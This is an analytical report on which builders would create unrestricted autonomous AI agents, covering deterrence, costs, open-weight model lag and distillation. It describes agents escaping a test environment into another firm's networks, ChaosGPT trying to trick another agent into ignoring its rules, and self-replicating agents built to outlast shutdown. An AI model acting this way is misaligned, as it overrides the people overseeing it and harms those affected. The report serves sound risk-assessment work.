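# Who would build unrestricted autonomous AI agents, and why

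## What an unrestricted agent is and how to assess who would build one

An AI agent pursues a goal by choosing a series of actions and carrying them out with tools. A chatbot can describe the flights to Lisbon, while an agent can pick one, fill in the airline's form and pay. Companies sell agents that write software, update customer records and shop online. Most of these agents have limits. They decline certain requests, check with a person before spending money, and stop when their user tells them to. Some developers would leave those limits out, for reasons ranging from convenience to crime, and some of these developers would be much easier to dissuade than others.

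An office vending machine run by an AI model illustrates the parts of an agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of the machine and told it to choose stock, set prices and make a profit. Claude found the speciality drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. By the end of the month, the machine had lost money.

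The model, Claude, made the decisions. It ran inside a *scaffold*, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. For a shop, the tools place orders and change prices, the memory holds a record of past sales, and the loop feeds each result back to the model so that it can choose the next step. Claude is a closed model, which means customers use it over the internet and Anthropic can cut them off. With an *open-weight model*, anybody can download the trained parameters, run them and alter them without the developer's supervision. If the vending machine had run on an open-weight model, the developer would have had no way to withdraw the model.

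A *builder* is anyone who trains, modifies, assembles or launches an agent, including someone who only combines parts that others made. Builders usually combine existing parts. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all of them relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The developers of seven had published their scaffolds for others to use. A builder could meet the index's criteria without training a model, since they required only that an agent work with little oversight, make at least three tool calls in a row on its own, change something outside the conversation, and handle vague instructions.

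### Five limits that can come off separately

An *unrestricted agent* is one whose builder has removed or left out some or all of these safeguards: refusals, human approval, limits on access and a reliable means of shutdown. Agents can therefore be unrestricted to different degrees. It also matters whether the agent could keep running without a human paying its bills, because that determines how much the other limits help once something goes wrong.

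Ordinary products already differ widely on these points. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and direct through apps such as WhatsApp, contrasts with OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* compares the two. HubSpot Breeze, a tool businesses use to set up office agents, is listed in the index.

| Dimension | Limit in place | Limit loosened or missing |
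|---|---|---|
| Refusals | A closed model turns down requests that its developer forbids | A builder alters an open-weight model so that it complies |
| Human approval | ChatGPT Agent asks before it sends an email or completes a purchase | OpenClaw enforces no approval once the user has set goals and permissions |
| Access to money and systems | HubSpot Breeze works mainly inside a company's own databases and tools | OpenClaw can make payments if its user allows it |
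| Shutdown | 20 of the 30 indexed agents have a documented way to pause or stop | HubSpot Breeze and three others have no documented stop |
| Running unaided | A person or company pays for computing, and can stop paying | The agent earns money and rents its own computers |

The two loosely controlled products in the table are loose in different places. OpenClaw has no compulsory approval, but its owner can close the program, and with Claude or ChatGPT behind it the agent keeps that model's refusals. Breeze has a narrow reach, yet a change in a database can set it going with nobody watching. (A stop that the documentation omits may still exist, so the shutdown row is weaker evidence than the others.)

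An approval step may not protect anyone in practice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of the permission prompts they saw, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the prompts. Anthropic has since replaced the prompts, by default on most of its plans, with a classifier, a program that checks each action and blocks the ones it rates as risky. In a trial with 1,053 paid testers, people caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands that experimenters had slipped in, while the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had none of their own code at stake, so working engineers may well check more carefully. Still, an assessor should ask whether anything, human or automatic, can block a harmful action, because the number of confirmation prompts is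 a misleading measure of safety.

Money causes a similar confusion, because some companies advertise agents with their own cryptocurrency wallets as autonomous. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, rejects the label because, although a wallet lets an agent trade and pay without a human approving each transaction, an operator can still switch off the model or the server. Some builders go further and place the agent in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer chip, where it generates its own keys. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes how even the person who launched the agent cannot extract these keys or sign in its place. That person has given up control of the money, but whoever owns the machine can still unplug it.

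An agent can disobey without being sovereign. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, an essay on AI policy, discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test environment and entered the networks of another AI company, Hugging Face, without any human's approval. The essay calls those agents rogue but not sovereign, because their parameters never left OpenAI's computers and somebody could have shut them down. A sovereign agent can also be well behaved. Builders who set out to make agents that nobody can shut down are therefore a separate concern from models that misbehave inside a lab.

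Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out what removing the plug would take, in four levels. At level 1 a human sponsor supplies the accounts and the computing, and stopping the agent is trivial. At level 2 the agent covers its own costs:

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud computing + transaction fees + failed attempts

Inference is the cost of running the model. Qu and colleagues cite one system whose maker reports a running cost of about a dollar an hour, and one agent that reportedly earned about $200 in a week from some 2,000 blog posts. If both figures applied to the same agent, a week of continuous running would cost about $168, so any profit after other costs would be small. Even a profitable level 2 agent stops running when its host account is closed. A level 3 agent can set up copies of itself elsewhere, and it persists if new copies appear faster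 than anyone removes them, for example if five appear each day and four are removed. A level 4 agent also rewrites its own methods when platforms change their defences.

In April 2026, Qu and colleagues knew of no agent that had reached the top level. One obstacle they named was poor performance on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, for which they cited a success rate of 2.5%. By November, Anthropic was reporting 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. That obstacle is now much smaller, though finishing a job is easier than finding customers and making a profit.

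### Why it matters who the builder is

A *cautious lab* is a developer that withholds or limits an agent on safety grounds even at some commercial cost. Its restraint prevents a dangerous agent from existing only if nobody else builds one, and others are trying. COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* examines Automaton, an open-source project whose makers describe it as a self-improving, self-replicating agent that needs no human and stops existing if it cannot earn enough to cover its costs. This description is the makers' own advertising and doesn't prove that Automaton can do these things, but it does show that someone wants to build such an agent.

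Restraint can still delay unrestricted agents and limit how many there are. Qu and colleagues make a similar point about control by cloud providers and governments, which they think affects how common self-sovereign agents become without ruling them out. They add that even rare agents could do disproportionate harm. This is persuasive for agents that copy themselves, but much less so at level 1, where fewer builders means fewer agents and each agent has an owner who can turn it off.

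Cautious labs also help other builders without meaning to. Qu and colleagues mention a demonstration in which Anthropic's agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler with little human guidance. A scaffold is a far smaller job. So a lab that declines to release an unrestricted agent can still reduce the skilled labour an outsider needs to build one, by selling a good coding assistant. Tools that speed up AI research also make the work easier for everyone who has access to them.

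### Three questions for every group

One way to judge how dangerous a malevolent actor is involves assessing its preferences, its willingness to act on them, and its resources separately, because an actor can have some of these without the others. Many people hold extreme views but will never act on them. A group with a history of violence but no money is less dangerous until it finds a rich backer or a sympathiser inside a lab gives it a model. Because resources can change suddenly, assessments of groups with bad intentions quickly become outdated.

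This scheme is too narrow for builders of unrestricted agents because it starts from people who want a bad outcome, and many builders don't. Someone who publishes a powerful model so that everyone can benefit may end up supplying it to malevolent people. The questions below therefore cover gains of any kind and treat willingness partly as a response to risk.

- Capability: does the group have the money, skill, computing power and access to models? An assessor can check budgets, published code and which models the group can actually run.
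- Motive: what does the group gain from removing each restriction? Prices, product claims, public statements and past launches are better evidence than a general label such as "reckless".
- Deterrability: how far could the prospect of punishment or failure keep the group from building or launching? Here it matters whether anyone can identify the builder, what the builder stands to lose, and how many outside services the agent depends on.

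Motives have to be assessed separately for each restriction, because removing each one brings a different gain. Removing the need for approval saves time. Anthropic says that business customers who adopted its automatic mode completed about 25% more code changes. Removing refusals lets an agent do work that the model's developer forbids. Removing dependence on any one platform protects income, because a suspended account or a policy change can end a profitable agent, as Qu and colleagues point out.

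A builder who wants to profit has a reason to keep some control over the agent, though. Qu and colleagues compare ways to divide an agent's earnings. The developer gets nothing if every copy keeps its own wallet, but profits if the copies share a wallet with the developer or hand over part of their surplus. Qu and colleagues expect these profitable arrangements to appear earlier. A shared wallet also lets the developer cut off the agents' funds. A fully independent agent is therefore more likely to come from someone running an experiment or acting on a belief.

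### When the threat of punishment works

*Deterrence by punishment* means discouraging an act by threatening a cost afterwards. The usual model comes from the economist Gary Becker. In the approach of Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, people weigh what an offence would bring them against what it would probably cost. In its simplest form, a builder holds back when

*p* × *L* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of getting caught, *L* is what the builder would then lose, and *G* is the gain from launching. The figures below are invented. Both builders are considering an agent that would do $50 million of damage.

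| Invented example | Funded company | Anonymous individual |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from launching, after costs (*G*) | $5 million | $20,000 |
| Most the builder can lose (*L*) | $40 million, all its assets | $500,000: savings of $30,000, and a prison term that weighs like a loss of $470,000 |
| Chance of getting caught (*p*) | 60% | 2% |
| Expected loss (*p* × *L*) | $24 million | $10,000 |
| Outcome | Holds back | Launches |

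The company's chance of getting caught is well above 12.5%, the break-even point below which launching would be worth the risk. The individual's break-even point is only 4%, but anonymity keeps the actual chance of getting caught at 2%, so launching is worth the risk.

Raising the damages a court could award from $50 million to $500 million would change nothing in either column, because neither builder could pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses people and firms whose assets are worth less than the harm they might cause. The problem becomes severe if the individual does not face prison. With only $30,000 to lose, that builder would go ahead unless the chance of getting caught rose above two in three.

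In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish the defendant who cannot pay from the defendant who never comes to court. A law that requires insurance or a deposit before launch deals with a builder who can be identified but has no money, but not with a builder whom nobody can find. An agent with its own wallet and no visible link to its maker is hard to trace.

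In the formula, doubling *p* and doubling *L* have the same effect. But *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the US National Institute of Justice's summary of research on real offenders, reports that the certainty of getting caught deters crime far more than the severity of the punishment. The research covers crime in general and applies to agent builders only by analogy, but it gives a reason to prefer better tracing over longer sentences.

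The condition depends on the builder's own estimate, which may be wrong. Suppose the company's managers believe that their agent will almost certainly behave, and put the chance of ever facing a penalty at 5%. Their expected loss drops to $2 million, less than the gain, so the company launches even though neither the law nor the danger has changed.

The condition also fails for someone who does not care about the penalty. *On the Loose* describes meetings with people, some of them well funded, who intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents as a kind of performance art, or because they are certain that computation can never be unsafe. This is one writer's account of private conversations, and these people may never act on their plans. If they mean it, then *G* is not a sum of money, and no plausible fine exceeds it. Qu and colleagues share the doubt that legal risk will stop builders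 who act from curiosity, ideology or malice when launching is cheap. Punishment would also come after the release, when a convicted builder may be unable to recall an agent that has already copied itself to other hosts.

*Deterrence by denial* lowers the expected benefit of an act by making it unlikely to succeed. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, compares it to securing a car. A thief expects less from breaking into a car with a camera, an anti-theft device and nothing valuable on the seat. Qu and colleagues suggest measures that would work in a similar way for agents, such as having cloud providers watch for automated bulk purchases of computing and having websites check for a human at sensitive steps.

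If such checks defeat half of all launches and each failed launch wastes $3,000, the anonymous individual's average return falls from $20,000 to $8,500 (half of $20,000 minus half of $3,000). That is less than the $10,000 expected loss, so this builder no longer goes ahead, even though the chance of being caught has not risen. Denial is limited because a builder turned away by one provider may try another, just as the thief in Swan's example may try the next car. Screening by one provider therefore protects the public only to the extent that other providers screen too.

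### Malice, indifference and honest mistakes

Writers on AI risk commonly separate misuse, where people do harm with AI, from misalignment, where the AI itself acts badly. Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research at OpenAI, proposed dropping the distinction. The distinction fits this subject badly. Someone who removes an agent's limits and tells it to make money by any means hasn't chosen fraud, but has chosen conditions in which the agent may later commit it. Qu and colleagues expect something similar even from agents that start out harmless, if spam or phishing turns out to pay better than honest work. It is more useful to establish the builder's state of mind, which determines what might help.

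Some builders want their agents to cause harm. Safety advice won't change what they do, and better documentation may even help them. Denying them the means to build such agents can work, together with investigations that find them early.

Others want income, speed or attention and are indifferent to the harm strangers may suffer. Liability suits this case well if the builder has assets and can be found, because it makes the person who made the decision pay for the damage. Qu and colleagues propose allowing an agent's own funds to be seized while still holding liable those who enable or profit from it. That would allow some money to be recovered even when the builder has little.

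Some builders misjudge the risk. Trend Micro reports that badly configured OpenClaw installations and unchecked add-ons exposed millions of records, including passwords and private messages, and the data often belonged to the users who had set up the software. In a less harmful case, Anthropic repeated its vending machine experiment with better models and a second agent as "CEO". Results in its own offices improved substantially, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A builder who had seen only the office results would have been reasonably but wrongly confident in the system. Harsher penalties do little to deter such people, because they do not think the penalties apply to them. Independent testing, safe default settings and published accounts of failures are more likely to help.

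The three can look identical from outside on launch day, but how the builder responds to problems afterward is more revealing. A builder who learns that the agent is sending spam and shuts it down had probably made a mistake, while one who knowingly leaves it running has become indifferent, whatever they intended at the start.

The five groups of builders (hobbyists, startups, accelerationists, criminal groups and states) also overlap. An accelerationist, someone who holds that AI development should go faster and with fewer restrictions, may also run a startup, and a state may hire criminals. Tools also move between groups. Trend Micro found users of Exploit.in, a criminal forum, discussing how to use OpenClaw add-ons to run botnets, networks of hijacked computers. An assessor should therefore classify a builder by what they are doing in a particular launch, count them only once, and redo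 the assessment when their circumstances change. A hobbyist who accepts investment can afford more computing and has more to gain from a risky release, but is also much easier to deter because they now have a registered company, a bank account and investors to answer to.

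## What a builder needs and when each group can get it

Building an unrestricted agent takes up to six things: a capable model, a scaffold, computing power to run the model, computing power to train it, skilled people, and money. Few builders need all six. Someone who rents a model doesn't have to train one and needs little engineering, but building a better model than anyone sells takes all six, in quantities that only a few companies and governments have.

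The scaffold is the easiest part to get. OpenClaw is free, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on people who abused Claude, mentions that even ready-made frameworks for attacking computer networks can be downloaded. The expensive parts are computing power and, for anyone who trains a model from scratch, people who know how.

### What running and training cost

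Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text usually a little shorter than a word. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for its newest model, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Agents read far more than they write because of the loop. An agent that reads 20 million tokens a day and writes 1 million (both numbers are invented) would cost $50 a day on Kimi, or about $1,500 a month, and $100 a day on Opus 5.5.

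Hard problems can cost more. In Lee (2026), *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, the research group Epoch AI gave the open-weight model GLM 5.3 a difficult software-security task and spent roughly $1,000 per success.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model too, so a builder can run a private copy. The model has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Stored at half a byte each, they fill 1.5 terabytes, nearly 50 times the memory of a 32-gigabyte gaming card. If 16 data-centre chips can hold and run the model, and each rents for an assumed $2.50 an hour, the private copy costs $40 an hour, or about $29,000 a month. For a single agent, most of that money pays for privacy, but at around 20 agents the private copy becomes cheaper than Moonshot's own service, provided the chips can keep up with them all.

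Training costs follow from a common rule of thumb:

training computation ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Leading developers seldom publish what a training run costs, so an assessor has to estimate it from quantities such as the number of training tokens and active parameters. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token, often a small part of the total. A hypothetical model with 50 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. Chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need 6.25 million chip-hours, which is 2,900 chips for three months and roughly $16 million at the same rental price. Failed experiments, data and salaries would add to that. A model that takes 100 times as much computation would cost about $1.6 billion and occupy 290,000 chips for the same three months.

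Training an existing model further can be far cheaper. By the same rule, 100 million tokens of extra training on the invented model cost only about $50 in computation. Real projects cost much more, because a large model ties up many chips at once and first attempts fail. A small project can still stay in the thousands of dollars, but a large one can't. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving its predecessor, Kimi K3, much more reinforcement learning (practice on tasks where a program or another model scores the results) across hundreds of kinds of task (Maier, 2026).

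### Three routes to a working agent

A builder can use a hosted model against its provider's terms, put a scaffold around an open-weight model, or train a model. The second and third routes can each be cheap or expensive. The costs in the table are rough estimates based on the assumptions in the worked examples.

| Route | Rough cost today | Who can afford it | Who could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
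| Hosted closed model, against its terms | $100 a day per agent | Many individuals, at least for a while | The provider |
| Large open-weight model, hosted | $50 a day per agent | The same people | The hosting company, though others may take the customer |
| Large open-weight model, private copy | $29,000 a month | Startups, wealthy individuals, organised criminals, states | The company renting out the chips, if the builder doesn't own them |
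| Small open-weight model on a gaming card | A few thousand dollars, once | Most hobbyists | Nobody at a distance |
| Further training of an open-weight model | Thousands to many millions of dollars | Hobbyists at the low end, companies at the high end | The data centre |
| Training a new frontier model | $1 billion or more | A few companies and rich states | Chip suppliers, data centres, investors, governments |

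On the first route, the model still refuses some requests and the provider can see what the agent is doing. Anthropic blocks suspicious requests and can demand proof of identity from accounts that seem to belong to resellers or to users in countries it doesn't serve. Determined customers get around this with proxy services, which open thousands of accounts under false names and pay with stolen cards. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it had linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic moved to a second pool. Account bans therefore work best against builders with few resources, such as a hobbyist who loses the agent when their only account is banned, and delay a large organisation by only an afternoon or so.

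The second route removes the provider's control. People can remove the safeguards on a downloadable model, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out. Some downloadable models have few safeguards to begin with. In a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

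An open-weight developer's best opportunity to limit misuse comes before release. According to Maier, Moonshot measured how well Kimi K3.1 Pro could write working programs that exploit security flaws, and deliberately reduced that ability before publishing the weights. A model that lacks a skill is harder to misuse than one trained to refuse, but removing the skill protects the public only if rival developers with equally good models remove it too.

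Builders on the third route depend on more people than other builders do, because they need chips, power, a building and usually investors. Any of these can fall through months before an agent exists.

### How far behind the open models are

The best open-weight model trails the best publicly available closed model by about three months. For each open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored as well on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

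This measure grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on November 4. The measure also ignores models that labs keep to themselves, as Raschka notes, so the lag behind the most capable models in existence may well be longer.

Open models are further behind closed ones in cybersecurity than in general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model in October 2026, scored about as well on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability as closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two other open models and puts them four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The tests differ, so the larger number from Epoch AI's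 index doesn't mean that the gap has widened again. On general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months for early 2026, so that lag looks steady rather than shrinking.

All of these figures may make the open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison across 17 benchmarks, found that they lag by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on private ones, whose questions outsiders can't see. The likely reason is that developers tune their models to the public tests or that test questions end up in the training data. A builder who wants an agent for unfamiliar work should probably expect the longer lag.

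### What a lag means for the tasks an agent can do

It's hard to know what three months means without some measure of what the models can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses the *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on hard tasks with checkable answers. On METR's tasks, which are mostly software, the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

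If the lag in months is *m*, an agent built on the older model has a horizon of roughly

27 hours ÷ 2^(*m* / 3.6)

The divisor is 1.8 for a three-month lag and 3.5 for a 6.5-month lag. The table applies the same calculation to models that fit on a consumer graphics card. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that such models match frontier performance within a year. The calculation is only illustrative, because the lags and the horizons come from different tests.

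| What the builder uses | Lag | Illustrative horizon now | When it would reach 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best public closed model | None | 27 hours | November 2026 |
| Best open-weight model, general ability | 3 months | 15 hours | February 2027 |
| Best open-weight model, cybersecurity | 6.5 months | 8 hours | Around the start of June 2027 |
| Best model on a consumer graphics card | Up to 12 months | About 3 hours or more | By November 2027 |

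The ratios are more reliable than the hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Plausible errors in those times changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. With errors of that size, the 15 hours in the table could be anything from 7 to 35, while the three-month ratio would stay between 1.7 and 1.9.

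Equal ratios also don't always mean equal differences in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The irregularity occurs between 2 and 30 minutes, far below the lengths in the table, so it matters mainly when extending the calculation to much weaker models.

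The same lag in months leaves a builder further behind in ability when progress is faster. Cotra describes horizons as doubling a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. At that rate, about one doubling every seven months, a builder three months behind could attempt tasks about three quarters as long as the leader's. At today's faster pace, the fraction is a little over half. But the builder will have the leader's current ability in three months, and may not need anything better after that. Someone who wants an agent to send spam, for example, has no need for the frontier once an open-weight model is good enough for the job. Defenders can use the lag to prepare, and The Decoder reports AISI's warning that a shorter cyber lag gives them less time to do so.

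Moonshot's release made the same weights available to hobbyists, criminals and intelligence agencies on the same day. Those groups then differ in what hardware they can run the model on, how many copies they can afford to run, and whether they can improve it.

### Distillation

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can shorten the lag. A developer sends the stronger "teacher" model a large number of questions and tasks, saves the answers, and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. This spares the student's developer much of the expensive trial and error that produced the teacher's abilities. Labs routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but the dispute is about developers covertly distilling a competitor's model.

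On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Anthropic published its own account that month, which named seven China-based labs and gave counts of the exchanges with Claude that it attributed to five of them.

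| Lab | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The other two labs got their material less directly. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, according to Anthropic, and MiniMax set up a shell company that sold access to American models, apparently to collect the conversations. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and kept answers for training.

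A funded company could afford even the largest of these campaigns. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens of answers, the answers would have cost about $6 million at Opus 5.5's price of $20 per million tokens. That is less than half the cost of the hypothetical $16 million training run. Buying through resellers or with stolen credentials could cost even less.

It is unclear how much of the Chinese labs' progress this explains. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed US official as saying that Washington sees distillation as the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July talks as a standard technique. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's leap to original architecture. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1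 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) says that K3.1 Pro improved even after Anthropic tightened its defences, and calls this a direct counterexample to the idea that Chinese models owe everything to distillation.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because Moonshot could have trained K3.1 Pro on exchanges it had collected earlier in the year. Anthropic's counts are evidence that labs collected Claude's answers on a huge scale, but they don't show how much worse the resulting models would have been without those answers. Anthropic also competes with these companies. Meta's Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model from 2024, was only 71 days behind at release by Raschka's measure, which suggests that distillation can't be the whole explanation. The most direct test would be to train the same model with and without the copied answers, but only the labs could run it.

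A hobbyist can benefit from distillation by downloading a model that someone else has distilled. That model may also have fewer limits than the original, since Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to models distilled from it.

Providers can make distillation harder. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy the cyber abilities of its Fable model, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model, where it judged the safeguards weaker. Withholding a model from the general public seems to work better. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which isn't publicly available.

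### One agent, a thousand agents, or a new frontier model

At the invented running cost of $50 a day, many people can run one agent. A thousand would cost $50,000 a day, or $1.5 million a month, which rules out nearly all hobbyists unless the agents cover their own costs. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that reportedly earned $200 in a week, or about $29 a day. At $50 a day, it would lose $21 a day, and a thousand copies would lose $21,000. Large fleets are plausible for builders who have a profitable use for them or a sponsor willing to lose money. A fleet is also easier to notice than a single agent. If one private copy of the model serves 20 agents, a thousand agents need 50 copies running on 800 chips, and a company renting out those chips will at least know that someone is using them.

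Few places have enough chips to train a frontier model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries combined. These shares measure where the chips are, not who owns or rents them, and a builder in Lagos can rent a server in Virginia. Location still matters for control, because a government can order a data centre on its own territory to stop. Washington and Beijing would have to allow a run on 290,000 chips or fail to notice it despite its size, while the 16 chips needed for a private copy of Kimi could be almost anywhere.

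This kind of scarcity doesn't last for any fixed level of ability. According to Bogaart and colleagues, new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, or increasing about 2.5-fold each year. A training run that would take 1% of the chips added this quarter would take 0.4% of those added in the same quarter next year. So matching today's best model keeps getting easier, even though leading the field stays out of reach for nearly everyone.

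### Which costs AI help brings down

AI assistants lower the cost of skilled labour most. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave participants eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program for further training, and randomly assigned each of them Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Both groups had an AI assistant, so the pilot measures the benefit of a newer one, not the whole benefit of having one. It covers a single task, but a relevant one, because a faster script saves chip time as well as labour.

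How much AI assistance saves a builder depends on how much of the budget goes on labour. If it halved labour costs, someone adapting an open-weight model with $4,000 of programming and $1,000 of computing would save 40% of the total. A company spending $16 million on computing and $4 million on staff would save 10%. Small builders who combine existing parts would therefore save a larger share of their costs than companies that train models.

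It does less for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A builder still needs somebody who can choose what to train for and tell whether an agent is ready. Careless builders can skip that expense, which makes their agents cheaper but more likely to go wrong in ways nobody planned.

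Some know-how stays hard to get because its owners keep it secret. AI now speeds up research inside the leading labs, but when METR examined this at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the reason, which was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

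AI help does little to change the price of chips, the supply of electricity or the need for an account with a hosting company. Better software gets more work out of each chip, but a builder with no chips gains nothing from it. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) describe a threshold beyond which these limits would matter less. AI agents past it could improve themselves or other systems to catastrophic levels of ability within about a year, with little computing power and help from no more than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. Clymer and colleagues call the mechanisms speculative and say that AI may never cross this threshold. If it did, a group that now has to wait for the next open-weight release could steal a leading lab's software once and then keep improving it without hiring a research team.

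## Hobbyists and independent developers

Hobbyists have the least money of the five groups, but building an agent doesn't take much. One person with a home computer can put a free scaffold around a rented model and have it answering emails within a weekend. So far these agents have mostly been a nuisance. They have deleted emails, sent floods of text messages, made a stranger lose their place in a gym queue and, in the nastiest case, publicly attacked a volunteer programmer. None of the owners in these cases seems to have meant to hurt anyone. The group matters mainly because it is large and the models its members rent keep improving without any effort on their part.

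### ChaosGPT

In spring 2023 an open-source program called Auto-GPT let ordinary users try an early kind of agent. It split a goal into smaller tasks, searched the web, saved files as memory and started other AI agents to help. In its "continuous" mode it kept going until it had finished. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023) describes a user who switched this mode on, named the agent ChaosGPT, and told it to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality.

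ChaosGPT searched for the most destructive weapons and found an article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It decided to tweet about the bomb to attract followers. It also asked a second agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, to research weapons. When that agent replied that it worked only for peace, ChaosGPT tried to trick it into ignoring its programming, failed, and went back to searching. By the time Vice wrote about it, ChaosGPT had posted two tweets and its account had 19 followers.

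This builder had dropped human approval and picked about the worst goal available, but the agent did no damage because the model was too weak. The episode is good evidence that at least one person was willing to give an agent a catastrophic goal, apparently for the sake of a video. The lack of damage tells us little about what would happen now, since the same person could rent a far more capable model. A closed model would probably refuse the goal, much as the GPT-3.5 agent refused to help, but an open-weight model with its refusals removed would not, and the best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones.

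### OpenClaw and Moltbook

OpenClaw started in late November 2025 as Warelay, a small tool for relaying WhatsApp messages. It was renamed Clawdis, Clawdbot, Moltbot and finally, on January 30, OpenClaw (Willison, 2026). By mid-February it had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars (a kind of public bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, then announced that he was joining OpenAI and would hand the project to an independent foundation. *Agents Unleashed* reports that the project drew 2 million visitors within a few days, and that Apple's Mac Mini computers sold out as hobbyists bought separate machines to run their agents around the clock.

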